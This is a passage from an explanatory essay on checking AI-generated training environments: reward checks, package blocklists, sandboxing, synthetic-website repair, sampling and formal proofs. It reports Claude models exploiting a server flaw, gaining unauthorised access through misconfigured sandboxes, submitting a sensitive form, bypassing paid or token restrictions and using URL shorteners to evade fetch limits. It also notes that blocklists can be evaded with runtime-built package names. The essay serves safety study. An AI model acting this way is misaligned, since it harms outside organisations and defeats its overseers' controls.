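possible inputs. A checker can evaluate the line on all of them, with a time limit in case the line never finishes. It can test whether the reward ever rises when only the contacts increase, and whether the line ever pays away from the target. The table compares these two tests with a cruder rule that rejects any line containing the word `contacts`.

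| Reward line | Crude rule | More contacts never pay more | Pays only at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1 if at_target else 0` | Accepts | Passes | Passes |
| `1 if at_target and contacts == 0 else 0` | Rejects | Passes | Passes |
| `speed` | Accepts | Passes | Fails |
| `contacts` | Rejects | Fails | Fails |

The crude rule guarantees that the line can't read the number of contacts, but it also rejects the line that requires a careful delivery. By Rice's theorem, any check on arbitrary programs that always finishes and never accepts a bad program must reject some good ones.

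The crude rule also misses indirect effects. If an obstacle stops the robot, `1 if speed == 0 else 0` rewards the robot for pushing against the obstacle. That line also passes the contacts test, which changes the number of contacts while keeping the speed the same, so only the target test would catch it.

### Restricting what a program can use

Designers can also limit which software libraries a generated program may load. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model that writes its own Python puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. A newly written program has to pass three tests:

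1. It runs on the given input and returns something without an error.
2. It uses no package from a list of forbidden ones, such as `sys` and `shutil`, that could harm the Python installation.
3. It returns the same output when it runs twice.

The paper describes the first test before the package check. If the software runs them in that order, a harmful program has already run by the time the check rejects it.

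A list of forbidden packages also does little to restrict anything that isn't on it. A Python program can assemble a package's name while it runs, so a search of the program's text may miss the name. A list of permitted functions is much stronger, provided the program cannot call anything else. A designer who enforces such a list has more or less built a domain-specific language, like the one in Autoverse.

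Two matching runs are also weak evidence that a program always gives the same output. If a program gives a different answer once in a hundred runs, the two outputs will still match about 98 per cent of the time.

The model loses one point when a proposal fails the tests, so training pushes it towards programs that pass, which will usually be ones without forbidden packages. But a program that loaded a forbidden package undetected would also avoid the penalty, and soft bounds tend to weaken under this kind of pressure.

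Even with these restrictions, training raised one model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 out of 100, without any collection of human-written puzzles. Zhao and colleagues also report that another model, trained in the same way, occasionally produced worrying lines of reasoning. Their three tests for puzzles would not detect this, because they don't examine the model that solves the puzzles.

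### Isolating the running program

An operating system can enforce hard limits on what a program does to the computer, whatever code the program contains. It can stop the program after a minute, cap its memory at a gigabyte and block its network access. These limits hold as long as the isolating software works, and nobody has to read the code or predict which programs would run forever.

Restricting an isolated program's network access and memory does not limit what the agent learns from it. A simulated burglary needs no network connection and little memory, and after the program ends, the agent keeps the skills it learned.

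Someone also has to set up the isolation correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline tests to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a wider review of the company's recent internal evaluations. Automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolation software. They did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The weak point seems to have been the set-up rather than the isolation software. The company has since added a classifier as a soft bound, which can help when the hard one is missing by mistake. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a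 test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Environments connected to live websites

Sometimes designers connect an environment to real websites on purpose. The engine then includes servers that other people run and can change at any time, so the designer no longer decides where the environment ends. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups what Claude did on such sites into four categories:

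- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and much less severe than that of the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

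The designers of these evaluations had not written the flawed server software or the form. The shortening services show the difficulty most clearly, because they supply a new address that forwards visitors to the original one. Anyone who limits what a tool may fetch would have to anticipate what every other service on the web could do with a permitted address. These cases came from evaluations and everyday use, not from generated training environments, but the same problem would arise with a generator that could send agents to live sites.

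Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This gives the environment a boundary again. Agents then have to practise on imitation websites, so it matters more whether the imitations work.

### Trial runs and validators

The simplest way to find out whether a generated environment works is to run it. AutoEnv, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, turns written themes into small worlds and tests each one in three stages. First, a simple agent plays briefly, and the system discards any world that crashes or hangs. Next, a validator, a checking program written for that world, tests the levels for basic properties such as whether the agent can reach the goal. Finally, a weaker and a stronger language model both play. If the weaker one consistently gets more reward, the system treats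 the reward as close to random and discards the world.

A world that passes these checks has working code and a reward that depends on ability, but it may still reward the wrong behaviour. In a corridor that rewards collisions, the stronger model would probably collide more often, so the comparison would support the faulty reward. The same coding agents write the world and its validator, so a misunderstanding could affect both.

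### Repairing synthetic websites

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many generated tasks an agent could complete at all. They had a language model create 500 imitation websites in six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare. The sites had 15 to 30 pages and an average of 12.4 defects each. The researchers' checker could find a solution within a limited number of steps for only 48.6 per cent of the tasks.

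One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The shop looked plausible, but the link to the shopping cart was broken. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page showed without putting anything in the cart. The success check required an order with the status "placed", but no button on the site could create one.

Their system describes each site as a set of pages, links, database records and tasks, plus a list of the buttons that may change stored data. It then checks and repairs the site in a loop:

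1. Ordinary code tests whether every page is reachable, every link leads somewhere and every displayed value has a matching database field.
2. Four copies of GPT-4 review the site. They look at its structure, its content, its consistency between pages and whether an agent could complete the tasks. When one finds a defect, the system asks the relevant others to look again at the affected parts.
3. For each task, the system searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the success check.
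4. It repairs the defects, giving priority to severe ones that affect many pages and tasks, and rechecks the affected parts.

The loop ends when no critical defect remains and every task has a working sequence. It takes about 18 minutes per site. The share of tasks with a solution rose to 94.8 per cent, and the average number of defects fell to 3.3.

A working sequence is strong evidence because anyone can replay it. A failed search shows less, since a longer solution may exist. The checker makes the same trade as in the corridor. By limiting the number of steps, it replaces a question that no algorithm can answer in general with one it can attempt.

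The 94.8 per cent figure might be too high because the repair loop optimises for the same measure that produces it. The researchers therefore wrote a second search program that the loop never used, and it solved 92.9 per cent of tasks in a sample. When they replayed a smaller sample themselves, the figure was 91.7 per cent.

The checks continue while the agent trains. When the agent presses a button that changes stored data, a language model proposes the change, and the simulator accepts it only if it alters permitted fields and leaves the database valid. Without this validation, the share of updates that broke one of the site's rules rose from 2.8 to 14.3 per cent, and the trained agent's success rate on new synthetic sites fell from 58.7 to 48.1 per cent.

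To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained a small neural network on different versions of the sites and tested it on three outside benchmarks:

| Training sites and reward | WebArena (selected tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward for finishing only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

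The last row also adds a reward for partial progress, which the simulator calculates from the database. The comparison doesn't specify whether the agents on unrepaired sites were also rewarded only for finishing. If they were, the repairs alone added 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points. The first gain is within the margin of error, but the other two seem reliable.

Invalid prices and placeholder text were the most common defects, but many had only a modest effect on training. Missing buttons and impossible success conditions were rarer and did the most harm, because the agent could not succeed whatever it did.

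These checks do not test whether a task is harmful. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues mention phishing as one possible misuse of more capable web agents. A generated site that trained an agent to send phishing messages could pass every check if its links worked and its tasks had solutions.

### Review by models and people

A language model can consider what a task is for, which a package list or a memory limit can't. The website study shows how reliable such reviewers are on concrete defects. The researchers labelled 1,286 defects in 80 unrepaired sites by hand and compared several methods:

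| Method | Share of defects found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 39.4% | 96.1% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| The full system | 87.2% | 91.5% |

Even the best method missed about one defect in eight. These were mostly things like broken links and contradictory prices, where people can agree on the right answer. Harm is harder to define, so a reviewer that looks for it may well do worse. A reviewer that sees one task at a time will also miss harm that comes from a combination of tasks.

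People can inspect a random sample instead. If a person inspects n environments and finds nothing wrong, then with 95 per cent confidence the true share of bad ones is below about

3 / n.

A clean sample of 300 therefore shows that fewer than about 1 per cent are bad. Sampling is good for finding common faults, but ruling out rare ones takes much more work. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, as the earlier leak calculation assumed, the person would need a clean sample of about 30,000. Checking them would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each, and a program of 2,000 lines may take longer than that to check.

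Ecoffet and colleagues suggest having people guide open-ended search more actively, for example by choosing which results to develop further, changing the incentives or stopping an agent that causes trouble. They expect this to be too expensive on a large scale, so they propose training a model of people's preferences to guide the search. That would reduce the work, but errors in the model would affect the whole search.

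### Why learnability filters don't help with harm

Learnability scores ignore what a task teaches, and in some cases they could even favour harmful tasks.

Zhao and colleagues reward their model for proposing a puzzle according to its success rate p on that puzzle:

reward = 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise.

Unlike p(1 − p), this score is highest for puzzles the model almost never solves. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once scores 0.875 and one solved four times scores 0.5.

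If someone applied this formula to tasks that a model might refuse, and counted each refusal as a failure, a harmful task that the model always refused would score zero, which happens to be useful. But a harmful task that it refused seven times out of eight would get the highest possible score. Training on that task would reward the one attempt in which the model complied.

### Proving properties of code

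Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, and not just to the source code. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

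OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives more detail on the project, which began with existing fuzz tests. These tests feed a program a huge variety of inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Software converted the tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the tested programs. The proofs total about 180 million lines.

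More than 2^500,000,000 different inputs fit within that limit, which is too many to test, but a proof covers them all. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published specification, which was possible because that specification already existed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof establishes only what its specification and its model of the program cover. They work for a verification company and argue that, as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

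A designer could state and try to prove that a generated environment's total reward never exceeds 100, that the robot never leaves the corridor, or that extra contacts never raise the reward. These are all properties of the program. "This environment teaches nothing harmful" is a claim about what some agent will learn from the program and how it will use that later. Nobody has a formal definition of this claim, so a designer can't try to prove it.

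A designer could also require the generator to supply a proof with each environment. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it was hard, so the system could automatically reject any environment without a valid one. This would put a hard bound on environments written in free code, but it would also exclude some good environments for which the generator couldn't find a proof.

It may be more practical to prove a limit once for the engine than separately for each environment. According to OpenNET, the project also produced an interpreter for a subset of Python and applied a verification tool called Verus to it. If someone proved that such an interpreter gives programs no access to files or the network, that limit would hold for every environment that runs in it.

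### Searching without trying forbidden results

Trial runs are a poor check when the designer wants to avoid the run itself. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for the problem of finding good results without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. For example, a search for robot controllers should never try one that damages the robot. The researchers ask when this is possible and what it takes to reach a given level of confidence.

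One proposed benchmark is based on the innovation engine, a 2015 system by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that evolves images. An image-recognition network scores each image for many categories, such as types of animal or household object, and the system keeps the highest-scoring image found for each category. It makes new images by varying the ones it has kept.

The benchmark would give the search algorithm a list of wanted categories and a list of forbidden ones. The algorithm would have to find high-scoring images for the wanted categories without ever producing one for a forbidden category. It could control only which images to vary. It might use the relationships between categories, for instance by avoiding images that resemble candles if matches were forbidden.

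Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler test, in which an algorithm must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a million evaluations without a crash, the algorithm would need to keep the risk per evaluation below about one in 20 million. It would also need some information about the walls in advance, because it could not learn where they are by hitting them.

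There seem to be no published results for either benchmark. A version for environment generators might be easier in one respect, because a system can restrict an environment's code, inspect it or prove something about it before an agent trains there. Researchers could have a generator produce solvable environments of certain kinds and count the forbidden ones that reach the agent. They could run the same test with a parameter space, a small language and free code to measure how well the checks make up for a wider encoding.
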